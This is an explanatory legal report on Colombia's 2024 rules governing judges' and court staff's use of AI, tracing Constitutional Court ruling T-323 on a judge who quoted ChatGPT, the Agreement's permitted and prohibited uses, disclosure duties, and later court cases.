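# Colombia's rules on the use of AI by judges and court staff (Agreement PCSJA24-12243)

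## Ruling T-323 and the making of the guidelines

Agreement PCSJA24-12243 governs how judges and court staff in Colombia may use artificial intelligence (AI). The Superior Council of the Judiciary (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura), which administers the country's courts and sets their policy on digital technology, issued it on 16 December 2024. The Council's regulations are called *acuerdos*, or "agreements", but they are binding rules rather than contracts. This one applies to every magistrate, judge and court employee, and to the judiciary's administrators (together, judicial officials).

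The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024) covers AI in general, but most of the worry behind it is about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound in response to a user's instruction, or prompt. They also produce hallucinations, which are false or inaccurate outputs such as a citation to a judgment that does not exist.

The rules originated in a lawsuit about medical fees, in which a judge copied answers from ChatGPT into the judgment. The Constitutional Court reviewed that judgment on 2 August 2024 in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), or ruling T-323. The Court let the judgment stand, but criticised how the judge had used ChatGPT and ordered the Council to write guidelines.

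The lawsuit was a tutela, a fast court action that lets anyone in Colombia ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. People can bring it against public authorities, private companies that provide a public service such as health care, and in some cases court decisions. One judge decides the claim and a second hears any appeal. The file then goes to the Constitutional Court, which receives more than 3,400 tutelas a day and selects a few for review. A chamber of three magistrates can confirm or change the judgment. It can also examine, on its own initiative, whether the earlier judges respected due process. The Court examined the use of ChatGPT under this power.

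### The judgment of 30 January 2023

A mother, whom the Court calls Blanca to protect the family's privacy, asked her health insurer to exempt her autistic son from the fees that patients pay towards their care and to cover his transport to therapy. She had no steady job, and the state's welfare register placed her in extreme poverty. The insurer replied that autism was not in itself a mental disability that qualified for exemption. She filed a tutela. On 7 December 2022 a municipal court ordered the insurer to waive the fees and cover the transport, but the insurer appealed.

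Juan Manuel Padilla, a circuit labour judge in Cartagena, upheld the order on 30 January 2023. Most of his judgment is conventional. He stated his thesis, listed the relevant articles of the Constitution, and relied on a 2016 precedent in which the Constitutional Court had granted transport and a fee waiver to another autistic child. He then found that the insurer had not disproved the mother's lack of money and that the fees were a barrier to care.

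At that point he announced that he would use generative AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", citing a 2022 law on technology in court proceedings. He transcribed four questions he had put to the free version of ChatGPT 3.5, along with its answers. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for therapy, whether judges should grant tutelas in these cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health services, and whether the Constitutional Court has decided similar cases favourably. The answers all supported the claim, though the one on granting tutelas added that each case depends on its own facts. Padilla explained that he wanted to save drafting time, after checking the information, and did not mean to replace the judge's decision.

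A first selection panel declined to select the case for review in April 2023. Two magistrates and the national ombudsman's office then urged its review, arguing that no Colombian statute or precedent governed AI in judicial reasoning, and a later panel selected it as a novel matter. The reviewing chamber questioned Padilla under oath and collected opinions from universities, civil society groups, a ministry, the Council and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

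### Why the judgment stood

The Court started from article 29 of the Constitution, under which only a competent judge or court may try a person. Colombian lawyers call this the guarantee of the natural judge. It requires an independent and impartial judge whom the law has designated in advance.

The Court also read the guarantee as requiring the judge to be human. The Constitution and the statute on the administration of justice refer to office-holders who are citizens with legal training, and no existing rule provides for a machine in that role. A decision that an AI system makes without a judge's own assessment is therefore invalid, however simple the case. The guarantee is also breached if a judge signs the decision but leaves the tool to interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give reasons or reach the result.

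AI use also puts other parts of due process at risk. If a judge overlooks a hallucination, the reasons in the judgment may be false, and false reasons can invalidate it. Bias in the training data can affect a judge's impartiality without anyone noticing. Two civil society groups, Fundación Karisma and El Veinte, warned the Court that a model trained mainly on text from richer countries might favour North American or European case law. A judge who types case data into a private company's system also gives that data to the company, and the Court held that this is unlawful unless the information is public.

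None of this had happened in Padilla's case, at least not to a degree that voided the judgment. The Corte Constitucional found that he had identified the law, studied the precedent, assessed the facts and decided before he turned to ChatGPT, and that its answers only supplemented his decision. The tool had therefore not replaced him, and he had not violated due process.

That finding rests on two weak pieces of evidence, the order of the sections in the judgment and Padilla's own sworn account. A judge who consulted ChatGPT first and wrote up the precedent afterwards could have produced the same document. Padilla gave his sworn account months later, when his own conduct was under examination. A dated chat log or an early draft would have been better evidence. The prompts do not help him much either, since two of them come close to asking how the case should end, and the Court remarked that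 they were aimed at the case's possible resolution.

The conclusion is still probably right. ChatGPT had almost nothing left to decide, because the municipal court had already reached the same result, the 2016 precedent was very close on its facts, and the insurer had offered little against the mother's account of her means. The test looks much weaker without a near-identical precedent, because most of the evidence might then be the layout of the judgment, which the judge controls. It can also be applied only to judges who disclose that they used AI. The Court noted that such use had so far come to light only when judges declared it themselves, which suggests that others had used these tools without saying so.

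The ruling's general rules are also in tension with its outcome. They allow AI for administrative work, support tasks and correcting or summarising text, provided the tool creates no content and interprets no facts. Padilla's four AI-generated answers were new content, and he offered them as part of the grounds for his decision. The Court called his use of the tool improper but held the judgment fully valid because he had done the essential reasoning himself. A judge can therefore breach the duties that come with AI, and may have to answer for it, without the judgment becoming invalid.

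### What the judge got wrong

On privacy the Court had no complaint. Padilla had entered no personal data and nothing from the boy's medical file.

The Court found, however, that the judge's disclosure was only partial, even though he had announced the tool and printed every question and answer. In its view, a judge must also explain how the system works and what its limits are, why the judge is competent to use it, why the case called for it, and what role the output plays in the decision.

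On 8 March 2024, three members of the staff of the Court's reporting magistrate put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again from separate accounts. One repeated his wording, while the other two first introduced themselves as a Colombian labour judge and a Colombian law student. The first question had produced an unqualified yes in January 2023, but the same wording now produced the reply that exemption varies from country to country. With the judge's introduction, the answer addressed Colombian law but made exemption depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. The Court concluded that answers change over time and with context, so a reader who sees only a question and its answer learns little about how reliable the answer is.

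In this small test, the staff ran each version once and left out one of the repeated questions by mistake, so the results can't show whether the answers differed because the system had changed or because answers ordinarily vary between runs. This barely weakens the conclusion, since unstable answers are a problem for a judge whatever their cause. The Court also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision, and took its answer of no as a sign that the tool knows its limitations. That inference is weaker, because ChatGPT generated this answer the same way it generates any other text.

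The failure of responsibility is the easiest to see. ChatGPT's first answer named Law 1753 of 2015 as the source of the fee exemption. That law is the national development plan for 2014 to 2018, and the exemption comes from other rules. (Colombia's health statute has a similar number, Law 1751 of 2015.) Padilla had written that he checked the information, but the wrong law still went into a judgment about a child's health care. The Court criticized him mildly, saying he had risked departing from the truth. It added that judges should not ask a general-purpose tool how to resolve a case. They should ask it only descriptive questions, such as what autism is or where to look for case law, and verify the answers.

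On review, the Court extended the transport order from therapy sessions to all the boy's medical appointments. It also told the insurer to inform clinics of the exemption so that they would stop asking his mother for money.

### The orders

The ruling's fourth, fifth and sixth orders concern AI. The fourth urged judges to weigh whether and how to use tools like ChatGPT, and required judicial officials to apply twelve principles. The fifth gave the Council four months from notification of the ruling to publish a guide, manual or guideline on generative AI. The sixth required the Council to circulate the ruling to every court and to continue training through the judicial school, the Escuela Judicial Rodrigo Lara Bonilla.

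A tutela judgment normally binds only the parties. The Court gave T-323 wider effect, so its criteria applied across the judiciary immediately and remained the working rules until the Council issued its guidelines. The Court described the criteria as a first, general approach to a fast-changing subject.

The fifth order requires the guide to follow the ruling as a whole and legal ground 423 in particular. Ground 423 defines the twelve principles in about a sentence each. Most are duties on whoever uses the tool, such as showing where its output appears in a decision, verifying that output and protecting personal data. Ground 423 barely covers which tasks are acceptable or what the Council itself must do. Ground 424 covers both in its list of the minimum content of the guidelines. It repeats the ban on replacing a judge's reasoning and names the permitted fields. It also calls for an identifiable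 human who answers for each use, coordination with other public authorities, and a system to monitor how courts use AI and publish the results. The Court urged the Council to find ways of identifying the decisions in which judges had used AI, which partly addresses the problem of undisclosed use.

It is unclear whether the Council met the four-month deadline, because neither the ruling nor the circular that distributed it gives the date of notification. The Council approved the Agreement on 11 December 2024 and dated it 16 December. The later date is within the deadline only if notification came on or after 16 August. The Council publicly welcomed the ruling on 13 August, but it could have done so before formal notification, so this does not prove that the Agreement was late.

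The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura complied with the sixth order sooner. In *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024), dated 23 September, it sent all judicial officials a link to the ruling and a plain-language summary. The summary is mostly faithful, but slightly more permissive in emphasis than the ruling. In it, the Consejo takes the ruling to mean that judges may use AI to help them issue decisions, provided they meet the duties the Court laid down. The judicial school, the Escuela Judicial Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, has since built a course of study on AI that refers to both the ruling and the Agreement, according to the school's outline.

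### Drafting the Agreement

The Council was working towards guidelines before the ruling in August 2024. In a July press release, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) mentioned testing uses of AI in the courts to identify guidelines. According to its statement of 13 August, *Judicatura respalda la decisión de la Corte Constitucional sobre el uso responsable* (2024), the first working meeting took place on 29 February with the Universidad de los Andes and the Universidad Externado. Further meetings included judicial officials, civil society and the technology industry, and staff tried out Microsoft's Copilot in workshops. Most participants, according to the statement, accepted that the need for human control grows with the tool's autonomy and its closeness to the decision itself. The Agreement's graded lists of uses follow the same principle.

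The Council compiled this work and a review of foreign and national rules in a technical document that supports the Agreement. The Universidad de los Andes lists the document in a register of AI policy instruments under a title that refers only to generative AI. The Court's order was also limited to generative AI, but the Agreement covers AI tools of every kind. On 10 October 2024 the Council formalised an alliance with UNESCO, which was preparing its own guidelines for courts and commented on the Council's work.

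The Council also surveyed judicial officials from 11 to 26 July 2024. About 30% of respondents had used AI at work, mostly commercial and free versions of generative tools, and 91.68% thought the judiciary needed guidelines.

*Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) analysed that survey, which had 3,152 respondents, together with two others from the same year. The other two surveyed judicial officials taking an AI course that the Universidad de los Andes ran with the judicial school, with 1,391 respondents at the start and 824 at the end. Across the surveys, 79 to 85% of respondents relied on free versions. The most common use, at 59%, was searching for case law, the task in which an invented citation does most harm. About 91% had received no formal training. Between 75 and 88% considered binding rules necessary for judicial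 officials.

These figures call for caution because people who sign up for a course on AI are not typical of a judiciary, and those who answer an electronic questionnaire about AI may be keener or more worried than those who ignore it. Reported use of generative tools rose from 26% to 44% over the course, but the second group was about three-fifths the size of the first, and those who stayed may have been more enthusiastic. Gutiérrez and Peralta therefore speak of a correlation. Their university also helped to teach the course, and Gutiérrez had submitted an opinion to the Court in the ChatGPT case. Still, it is believable that many judicial officials were using free chatbots without training or rules, and that they knew they lacked both.

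### From twelve principles to fifteen

Article 3 of the Agreement lists fifteen principles. Eleven come from the Court's twelve, often in nearly the same words, and the other four are additions.

| Ruling T-323, ground 423 | Agreement, article 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | Kept |
| Responsibility | Responsibility and informed use | Kept; users must also account for the tool's limitations |
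| Privacy | Protection of personal data and privacy | Kept; adds duties under data law and internal policy |
| No substitution of human rationality | No substitution of human rationality, and attribution | Kept and extended |
| Seriousness and verification; human control | Human supervision, control and verification | Two merged into one |
| Risk prevention | Risk prevention | Kept |
| Equality and equity | Equality and equity | Kept |
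| Ethical regulation | Ethical regulation | Kept; adds the Ibero-American code of judicial ethics |
| Good practices and collective standards | Good practices and collective standards | Kept |
| Continuous monitoring and adaptation | Monitoring, improvement and continuous adaptation | Kept |
| Suitability | Suitability | Kept; the user needs a clear and justified purpose |
| None | Primacy of fundamental rights | Added |
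| None | Collaborative governance with many participants | Added |
| None | Information security | Added |
| None | Explainability | Added |

The extension to the fourth principle has the most legal weight. The Court had said in general terms that AI cannot replace human action and responsibility. The Agreement lists activities that AI may never take over, including giving reasons, analysing evidence and applying the law, and it attributes every decision made with AI to the judge who issues it.

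The merger dropped part of what the Court meant by human control. For the Court, people affected by a decision had to be able to have it examined, with access to the relevant information and appeals resolved by human authorities. The merged principle keeps the wording on verification but assigns the scrutiny to the judicial officials who used the tool. Parties can still contest AI output under the transparency principle, but article 3 no longer mentions appeals to a human authority.

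The Agreement adds explainability to the list, though the Court had already discussed it at length in the ruling and told judges to avoid "black box" systems, whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. Article 3 of the Agreement is less strict, since it allows judicial officials to use tools that offer evidence or reasons for their results but does not forbid other tools. Many respondents were using free chatbots in 2024, so a strict rule would have barred much of what they already used.

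## What judges and court staff may and may not use AI for

Chapter 2 of the Agreement sets rules for applying the principles. Article 4 lists the tasks for which judicial officials may use AI, article 5 covers tasks outside that list, and article 8 limits the use of AI for both.

Article 1 makes the rules compulsory only for judicial officials, so the Agreement is just guidance for everyone else involved in the justice system, such as lawyers. Lawyers answer for reckless litigation under the General Procedural Code, which the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026) applied to a lawyer in February 2026. It is less clear whether the rules bind prosecutors. The Constitution places the prosecution service in the judicial branch but gives it administrative autonomy, and article 1 does not mention prosecutors. The service adopted its own AI policy on 6 April 2026, in the Fiscalía General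 de la Nación's *Resolución número 0-0077 de 2026* (2026).

Which rules apply also depends on the kind of tool. Articles 4 and 8 cover AI of every kind, including software that only sorts files or transcribes speech. Article 5 covers only generative AI. The articles on choosing a tool, learning its limits, checking its output and disclosing its use (6, 7, 9 and 10) are also mostly limited to generative AI.

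### The permitted uses

Article 4 lists 37 uses in three groups. Judicial officials may use any tools available to them for all of these, provided they respect article 8. They do not need the Council's approval.

Group 4.1 covers administration and support for judicial work. Officials can use AI to draft letters, reports, speeches and emails, correct the grammar of their own texts, schedule hearings, help with minutes and reformat citations. The group has no special conditions, which is reasonable for speeches and scheduling. But it also includes translation, without limiting it to administrative papers. A mistranslated contract or witness statement can change the outcome of a case, and the only safeguard is the Agreement's general duty to verify what a tool produces.

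Group 4.2 contains 24 uses whose results officials must review in detail before relying on them. Many concern legal research, such as searching case law, suggesting sources and summarising final judgments. Others involve the case file, such as transcribing hearings, extracting information, checking whether the parties have filed every document and identifying repetitive cases. AI can also help draft procedural orders (*autos de trámite*), which move a case along without deciding it, and improve or condense the text of a decision. One item allows AI to help generate ideas, alternatives or arguments, which is much closer to a judge's real work than other items in the group, such as sending reminders or converting documents to an editable format.

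Group 4.3 has only five uses, and they require special attention to transparency, responsibility and privacy:

- simulating decision scenarios in a specific case
- help with arithmetic and mathematics
- help with tasks that affect the reasoning of a decision
- help with summaries of facts and testimony
- analysis and help with decisions in cases that raise standardised, recurrent legal problems

The Agreement does not explain why group 4.3 includes arithmetic, but a wrong sum can change a pension or a prison term, and the chatbots of 2024 often miscalculated. It also does not define the special attention these uses require. Article 8 treats groups 4.2 and 4.3 alike, and the fullest disclosure duties depend on whether AI affected a substantive decision, regardless of group. In practice, group 4.3 is mostly a warning that its uses are close to forbidden ones.

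For any use outside the list, article 5 allows only generative tools that the Council has chosen, provided, endorsed or enabled. Few tasks fall outside the list because it is so long. The most important is probably writing the first draft of a whole judgment, since article 4 mentions only procedural orders and improvements to existing text. The other limits would still apply to a tool the Council had approved.

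Article 5 also leaves a gap for software that is neither on the list in article 4 nor generative, such as a statistical program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Either the list is exhaustive and such software is forbidden, or only the general principles and article 8 apply to it. The answer hardly matters for the reoffending program, because article 8 excludes AI from value judgments, but the question remains open for less intrusive software.

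### The limits

Principle 3.6 bars AI from replacing the judge, including in assessing facts, interpreting the law and deciding cases. The decision is always attributed to the judge, so no judge can blame the tool for an error. Court staff remain responsible for their own use of AI.

Under the more specific rules in Article 8, officials are to avoid the free versions of general or commercial chatbots for any task (item 1). In 2024, most of those who used AI at work relied on these versions, so the rule required many people to change their habits. Officials must also not use a tool if they notice that it could harm human rights (item 5). This rule applies only when someone notices the risk, and it includes no test for such harm.

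Item 6 bars officials from entering personal, sensitive or confidential data into a tool that appropriates it, allows others to share it or uses it to retrain a model. The ban has to be conditional because officials cannot transcribe a hearing or summarise testimony without processing personal data. Ruling T-323 was stricter, since the Court considered it unlawful to give a private company any case data that was not public. A contract that prevents the company from keeping or reusing the data would satisfy item 6, but it is less clear that it would satisfy the Court.

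Items 3 and 4 set the limits closest to the decision itself. The English version of the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) on the Council of Europe's website prints the start of group 4.2 before group 4.1. It also translates *prescindir* ("to do without") as "disregard" in both items, so a reader could conclude that a judge may ask AI to assess the evidence and then ignore the answer. The Spanish text bars judges from using AI for that task at all.

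### Where help becomes delegation

Item 3 excludes AI from assessing evidence, scrutinising facts, making value judgments and solving legal problems. Item 4 excludes it from applying the law, giving reasons or adopting decisions when the official relies "exclusively" on the tool's answers. Yet group 4.3 allows AI to simulate decisions in a specific case and to help with decisions on recurrent legal problems, both of which seem to require the tool to solve a legal problem.

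One way to resolve the conflict is to give article 8 priority. Article 4 makes its permissions subject to the duties in article 8, and item 3 has no exceptions. On this reading, the tool may help with recurrent cases only by finding the standard text and filling in names and dates, and it may not propose an outcome. But then "simulation of decision scenarios" means almost nothing, and the Council presumably included it for a reason.

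A looser reading, based on the word "supplant" in principle 3.6, would let AI contribute at any stage as long as the judge makes the final assessment. It treats item 3 as repeating this principle, which requires reading "exclusively" into item 3, although the Council put the word only in item 4. It would also let a judge ask AI for a full evaluation of a witness and then agree with it. Even "exclusively" is a weak limit, because a judge who adds one citation to a chatbot's answer can deny having relied on the answer alone.

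Under a middle reading, the judge may use AI to look for objections, test alternatives or improve the wording, but only after assessing the evidence and reaching a provisional answer on the law. Item 3 then forbids asking the tool for the solution, while 4.3 permits work on a solution the judge already has. This reading gives effect to both provisions and matches the Constitutional Court's reason for letting the ChatGPT judgment stand. It is probably the best of the three, though here too readers cannot tell from a finished judgment when the judge consulted the tool.

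Ruling T-323 also counts against the most permissive versions of 4.3, because the Corte Constitucional recognised a constitutional right to a human judge, and the Council cannot relax that right by regulation.

Summaries of testimony raise the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Ceballos (2026), in *Corte Constitucional fija límites al uso de la IA en la justicia*, reported a radio discussion in which the lawyer Daniel Largacha distinguished summarising evidence from assessing it, which only the judicial official may do. The distinction is sound, but every summary leaves something out. If it omits a hesitation or a small contradiction, a judge who reads only the summary may find the witness more convincing than she was. Comparing the summary with the recording or transcript would reveal the omission, but would use up some of the time saved.

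### Does article 8 rule out commercial models?

Item 2 of article 8 applies to groups 4.2 and 4.3. Officials must not use tools if they cannot find out where the training data came from, how the tool processes it "or" how the tool works. They must judge this from the terms of use and any other means available. Companies usually describe the training data of their leading models only in general terms, and even specialists cannot fully explain how a large model arrives at an answer. If officials must be able to find out all three things, item 2 may rule out most commercial models, including paid versions, for everything from case-law research upwards.

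The Spanish sentence can also be read more leniently. It may mean only a tool that reveals none of these things, so partial openness would be enough. Or a general description may count as knowledge, since item 2 refers officials to the terms of use and does not require a technical audit.

The rest of the Agreement mostly supports a lenient reading of item 2. Item 1 targets only free chatbots, which would be odd if item 2 also excluded most paid ones from judicial work. When the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura selects generative tools for the whole judiciary, article 11 only requires it to consider choosing ones with more transparent training data. It would be strange to hold a municipal judge to a higher standard than the Council, although the Council has specialists and impact assessments to help it manage an opaque tool. The strict reading would also bar an opaque program that only turns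 scanned pages into editable text, because that task is in group 4.2.

A lenient reading is therefore more plausible, but it gives item 2 little effect. It also requires judges to decide for themselves how much a company must disclose, and a judge who decides wrongly breaches a binding duty.

### A routine pension claim

Suppose a widow claims a survivor's pension. The pension fund refuses, arguing that her husband had paid too few weeks of contributions and that the couple had separated. The judge hearing her case has decided dozens of similar claims.

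Under 4.1, the judge can use AI to schedule the hearing and polish a letter to the fund. Under 4.2, a tool can check that the file is complete, extract the contribution periods, look for precedents and help draft the order admitting the claim. The judge must then review each result in detail. Under 4.3, a tool can add up the weeks and summarise what the neighbours said about the marriage. The judge may not do any of this in a free chatbot. The file contains the widow's personal data, so the judge needs a tool whose provider will not appropriate the data, allow others to share it or train on it.

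Only the judge can decide whether the neighbours are believable, whether the couple was still together, and how to resolve a disputed legal point, such as who bears the loss if an employer deducted contributions but never paid them to the fund. A judge who uploads the file, asks AI whether the widow qualifies and copies the answer breaks principle 3.6 and items 3 and 4 under any reading. A judge who has already concluded that she qualifies may ask AI for the fund's best counterargument under the loose and middle readings, but probably not under the strict one, even though 4.2 lets AI help generate arguments.

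The hardest version arises when a judge has settled the legal rule in earlier cases and wants a tool to apply it to each new file and propose a result for her to check. This is also the most tempting version for a court with a backlog, and it is close to what 4.3 describes as help with recurrent cases. The strict reading forbids it, the loose one permits it, and the middle one requires the judge to assess the facts before looking at the proposal, which removes much of the benefit. If she wants the tool to write the whole judgment, article 5 also requires her to use a tool that the Council has approved.

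### The draft conviction in Cali

The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STP21973-2025*, a tutela ruling of 2 December 2025, applied these limits to a criminal trial. The defendant was charged with sexual offences against a child under 14. On 19 September 2025, the day set for closing arguments, his defence asked the judge to step aside because it had found a draft judgment in the digital case file. The draft carried the judge's signature, sentenced the defendant to 18 years in prison, and treated the closing hearings as if they had already taken place.

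The trial court replied that an employee had uploaded a working draft by mistake. The judge refused to step aside, and a neighbouring court backed her, reasoning that she had not yet reviewed or changed the text. The defendant filed a tutela, which the Superior Tribunal of Cali denied in October.

Part of the draft was evidently a chatbot's reply. The transcript of the victim's testimony was followed by a sentence thanking the user for sharing it, then an analysis of how useful the testimony would be for a conviction, covering the witness's credibility, the corroboration of her account, intimidation and the standard of proof. The analysis ended with an offer to write up the evidence for the judgment. The Corte Suprema de Justicia inferred from the language, structure and content that someone had used generative AI, though it did not identify the tool or the user.

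The defendant won his tutela because the trial court had drafted a conviction before hearing the closing arguments, and he and his lawyer had seen it. The Supreme Court held that this violated the presumption of innocence and the right to an impartial judge. It sent the case to the next court in line without annulling the trial. A draft written without AI would very likely have led to the same result. On AI, the Supreme Court only urged the trial court to follow the Agreement strictly in future.

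The newspaper El Cronista gave AI more prominence and reported that the ruling bars AI from drafting decisions that imply conclusions about guilt. That goes a little beyond the text, which forbids AI to replace a judge in interpreting facts, assessing evidence, giving reasons and deciding, but accepts that judges may use AI when necessary and relevant.

The Supreme Court's wording favours the looser reading of article 8. It cited principle 3.6 and item 3 together, and took them to mean that AI may not replace the assessment of evidence or the judge's decision. But it applied them to the facts more strictly than that wording suggests. It held that the AI analysis went completely beyond the permitted uses, although it acknowledged that it did not know whether the analysis had reached the final judgment. Asking AI to assess the testimony and pasting the result into a draft was apparently enough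 to break the rules. The court contrasted this with mechanical help, style corrections and a neutral synthesis of the evidence, so the testimony summaries in 4.3 seem to be permitted.

The court was most surprised by the prompt's slant towards conviction. Item 3 would also rule out an even-handed analysis of the witness, because it bans using AI to assess evidence, whatever the prompt asks for. The ruling does not examine whether the child's testimony had gone into a tool that stores or reuses data, which is an obvious question under item 6.

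### The Discipline Commission

The National Judicial Discipline Commission can sanction judges, court staff and lawyers, so its view of the permitted uses matters in practice. Mauricio Rodríguez, one of its magistrates, took part in the same radio discussion as Largacha. According to Ceballos, he said the Commission had issued a decision on 13 May 2026 defining the operational and support activities for which the judiciary may use AI.

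Rodríguez's examples of acceptable use were administrative tasks, summaries and finding material that helps in drafting a decision. He ruled out AI for assessing evidence, judging a person's conduct in criminal or disciplinary proceedings, giving reasons and making the final decision. His reported remarks do not make clear which of these examples come from the May decision, or whether the Commission sanctioned anyone. The acceptable uses all fit easily within article 4. None involves simulated outcomes or recurrent cases, so a judge who wants a tool to propose results in routine pension claims would learn little from his account.

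## Checking AI output and disclosing its use

The Agreement gives judicial officials duties both before and after they use generative AI for a permitted task. For example, the judge in the widow's pension case wants to know how higher courts have ruled when an employer deducted contributions but never paid them to the fund. Article 4 lets her use AI to look for precedents. Articles 6 and 7 cover what she must do first, article 9 covers how she checks the answer, and article 10 covers what she must disclose.

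### Before the prompt

Under article 6, the judge must define the task clearly, consider whether another kind of tool would be safer or more reliable than generative AI, and make sure the tool she chooses suits the task.

For legal research, there is nearly always a more reliable tool than a language model. As the Corte Suprema de Justicia explained in order AC739-2026, a legal database returns records as they were stored, while a language model writes new text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and has no internal way to check the result against the outside world. Some AI tools first retrieve documents from a verified collection, which makes fabrications rarer, but they can still miss the right ruling or misstate it. Colombia's high courts have free public search engines, and the Council runs one that covers several branches of the courts.

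A chatbot may still help a judge who doesn't know which terms to search for. Article 6 only requires her to consider the alternative. It doesn't require a written record, so nobody reading the file later could tell whether she had done so.

Article 7 requires judges and court staff to learn what the tool does well, how accurate it is, where it tends to fail and what happens to the information they enter. They must also get training and read the terms of use before using it. But knowing the risks may not change habits much. Gutiérrez and Peralta found that the share of respondents who used AI to search for case law did not change after a course that stressed the limitations of chatbots. They concluded that the judiciary cannot rely on training alone. However, the figure doesn't show whether respondents had started to check the results, which may matter more.

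### Checking the answer

Principle 3.9 makes officials responsible for strictly scrutinizing any decision in which they use AI. Article 9 requires them to verify that the tool's results, and the sources and data it cites, are true, relevant and sufficient.

Suppose the chatbot gives the judge three rulings with quotations, all favourable to the widow. To check that they are true, she has to find each ruling in an official database and compare the quotation with the text. Confirming that the ruling exists is not enough, because AI tools also attribute invented passages to real rulings. To check that the rulings are relevant, she has to read enough of each one to see that it concerns unpaid contributions and not, say, a late application.

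Sufficiency is the hardest to check, because the judge has to do her own search for what the answer left out, such as a contrary ruling or a recent change in the case law. The wording of the prompt also matters because, as the Corte Suprema de Justicia noted, generative models tend to produce answers that fit the premise of the question. A judge who asks for rulings in the widow's favour is therefore likely to get them.

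Article 9 also requires officials to follow the provider's terms on proper and prohibited uses. A judge who uses a tool in a way the provider forbids therefore breaches the Agreement, even if article 4 permits that use. The provider can change its terms without consulting the Council.

### What officials must disclose

Principle 3.15 requires officials to be clear and precise about how they used AI, to what extent, and where the results appear, so that those affected can contest them. Item 7 of article 8 forbids officials from passing off AI-generated text as their own or citing it improperly.

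Article 10 sets out the details for generative AI. Officials must expressly report any use of it in their work. Read literally, this includes tidying up an email, and the article does not specify who should receive the report. When the use affects a substantive decision, they must also record:

- the name of the tool, the model and the provider
- the date of use
- that they read, understood and accepted the terms of use
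- what they used the tool for, and in detail how
- the prompts
- the exact location of any output they reproduced or incorporated, with quotation marks, bold, italics or similar marking to set it apart

The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura lets officials put this information in the case file or in the decision itself, in the main text, a footnote or an annex. An annex satisfies article 10, but a footnote beside the passage it concerns better serves the aim of principle 3.15, because someone who has just lost a case will read the judgment but may never open an annex elsewhere in the digital file.

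A proper note would let the pension fund's lawyer look up the rulings the chatbot cited, argue that the prompt favoured the widow, or object to the tool itself. The lawyer could still challenge the reasoning without a note, but would not know that some of it came from the chatbot.

Marking AI text is useful mainly for copied passages. Article 4 lets judges use AI to improve the wording of a draft. This may change a few words in every sentence, and readers would learn little if the whole judgment were marked. If a chatbot suggests an argument and the judge writes it in her own words, there is no AI text to mark, but she must still record the purpose and the prompts. Gutiérrez and Peralta reported in June 2025 that officials were still unsure which uses to declare, and when, how and where to declare them.

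### A note for the ChatGPT judgment

Juan Manuel Padilla's judgment of January 2023 predates the Agreement, so article 10 never applied to it. A note that met the article's requirements might have looked like this:

> *This is an illustration, not part of the judgment.* The court used OpenAI's ChatGPT, version 3.5, on (date of use) to extend the arguments for a decision already adopted and to save drafting time. The judge read, understood and accepted the terms of use. After completing his own analysis, he entered four questions and copied the answers in full. Each question appears word for word above its answer. The answers are in italics and follow the court's own analysis.

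Padilla had already supplied the tool's name, his purpose, and the questions and answers. His judgment lacked the date of use, the declaration about the terms, and a detailed account of how he had used the tool, including whether he had consulted it before or after deciding. The date is useful because the tool's answers change over time, as the Corte Constitucional found. The declaration is less useful to readers, who cannot check whether the judge read the terms.

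Article 10 does not require officials to describe how they checked the output, so Padilla could have written a complete note and still made the judgment's worst mistake, citing the wrong law. Officials also don't have to disclose whether they used a free version, although they are supposed to avoid free chatbots under article 8. Article 10's list mostly omits the wider explanations expected under ruling T-323, such as the tool's limits, though principle 3.8 covers part of them. A careful judge would add these points and a sentence on how the output was checked.

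In a footnote to AC739-2026, Martha Patricia Guzmán Álvarez, the Supreme Court magistrate who signed the order, disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, had helped to produce the summary at the end. According to the footnote, the tool received an anonymised version of the document and the result underwent professional review. The footnote omits the date of use and any acceptance of the terms, and it paraphrases the prompt. This is not necessarily a breach, because a summary of reasoning that is already complete arguably does not affect the decision.

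The summary does not quite match the order. It lists four criteria for grading a lawyer's fault, including the proportion of false citations and whether they were central or marginal to the argument. The body of the order applies some similar considerations to the lawyer's conduct but never sets out that list. The summary also quotes a sentence that is worded slightly differently in the body. The tool may have worked from an earlier draft or added the list itself. A dated note with the full prompt would have made it easier to find out which.

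### Burden and silence

Writing the note may take longer than a quick search. A long session can involve dozens of prompts, some with personal details and others with ideas that the judge later rejected. If the pension judge asks an AI tool for the fund's best counterargument, she may have to show that prompt to the fund, which could use it in an appeal. This gives her a reason not to ask, or not to disclose that she did.

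AI use is easy to leave undisclosed because, as Gutiérrez and Peralta point out, no reliable tool can detect AI-generated text. If an employee uses chatbot text in a draft decision, the judge will not know unless the employee mentions it. Judges who want to comply therefore depend on their staff to tell them about AI use.

Officials also have an incentive not to disclose their use of AI. Padilla disclosed his use of ChatGPT and ended up answering questions under oath, while the AI analysis in the Cali conviction became known only because someone uploaded the draft by mistake. An official who expects to be criticised for disclosing AI use, and not to be caught otherwise, has little selfish reason to disclose it. The risk of non-disclosure is greatest for the uses that parties most need to know about, since few officials would mind admitting that they used a chatbot to correct punctuation.

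Disclosure is also a poor measure of how far the judge relied on the tool. Officials must include their prompts, but not answers that they read and chose not to copy. A judge might correctly mark a harmless definition she pasted in, but leave out the chatbot's assessment of a witness, which changed her mind. Another judge might look dependent on AI because her ruling includes a page of its text in italics, even though she had already reached her conclusion. Even a dated log of the whole conversation would not show how much it influenced a judge's decision.

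The duty to disclose still has some value, because a note gives the parties something to check and having to write one may discourage the crudest copying. But the duty works mainly on officials who are already willing to be open about their use of AI.

### What happens after a breach

None of the Agreement's 16 articles provides for sanctions, and a breach does not automatically void a decision. Under other law, a party can challenge the decision through an appeal or, in some cases, a tutela, and the National Judicial Discipline Commission can investigate the official. Ruling T-323 also warned that judges who use AI imprudently may be held liable.

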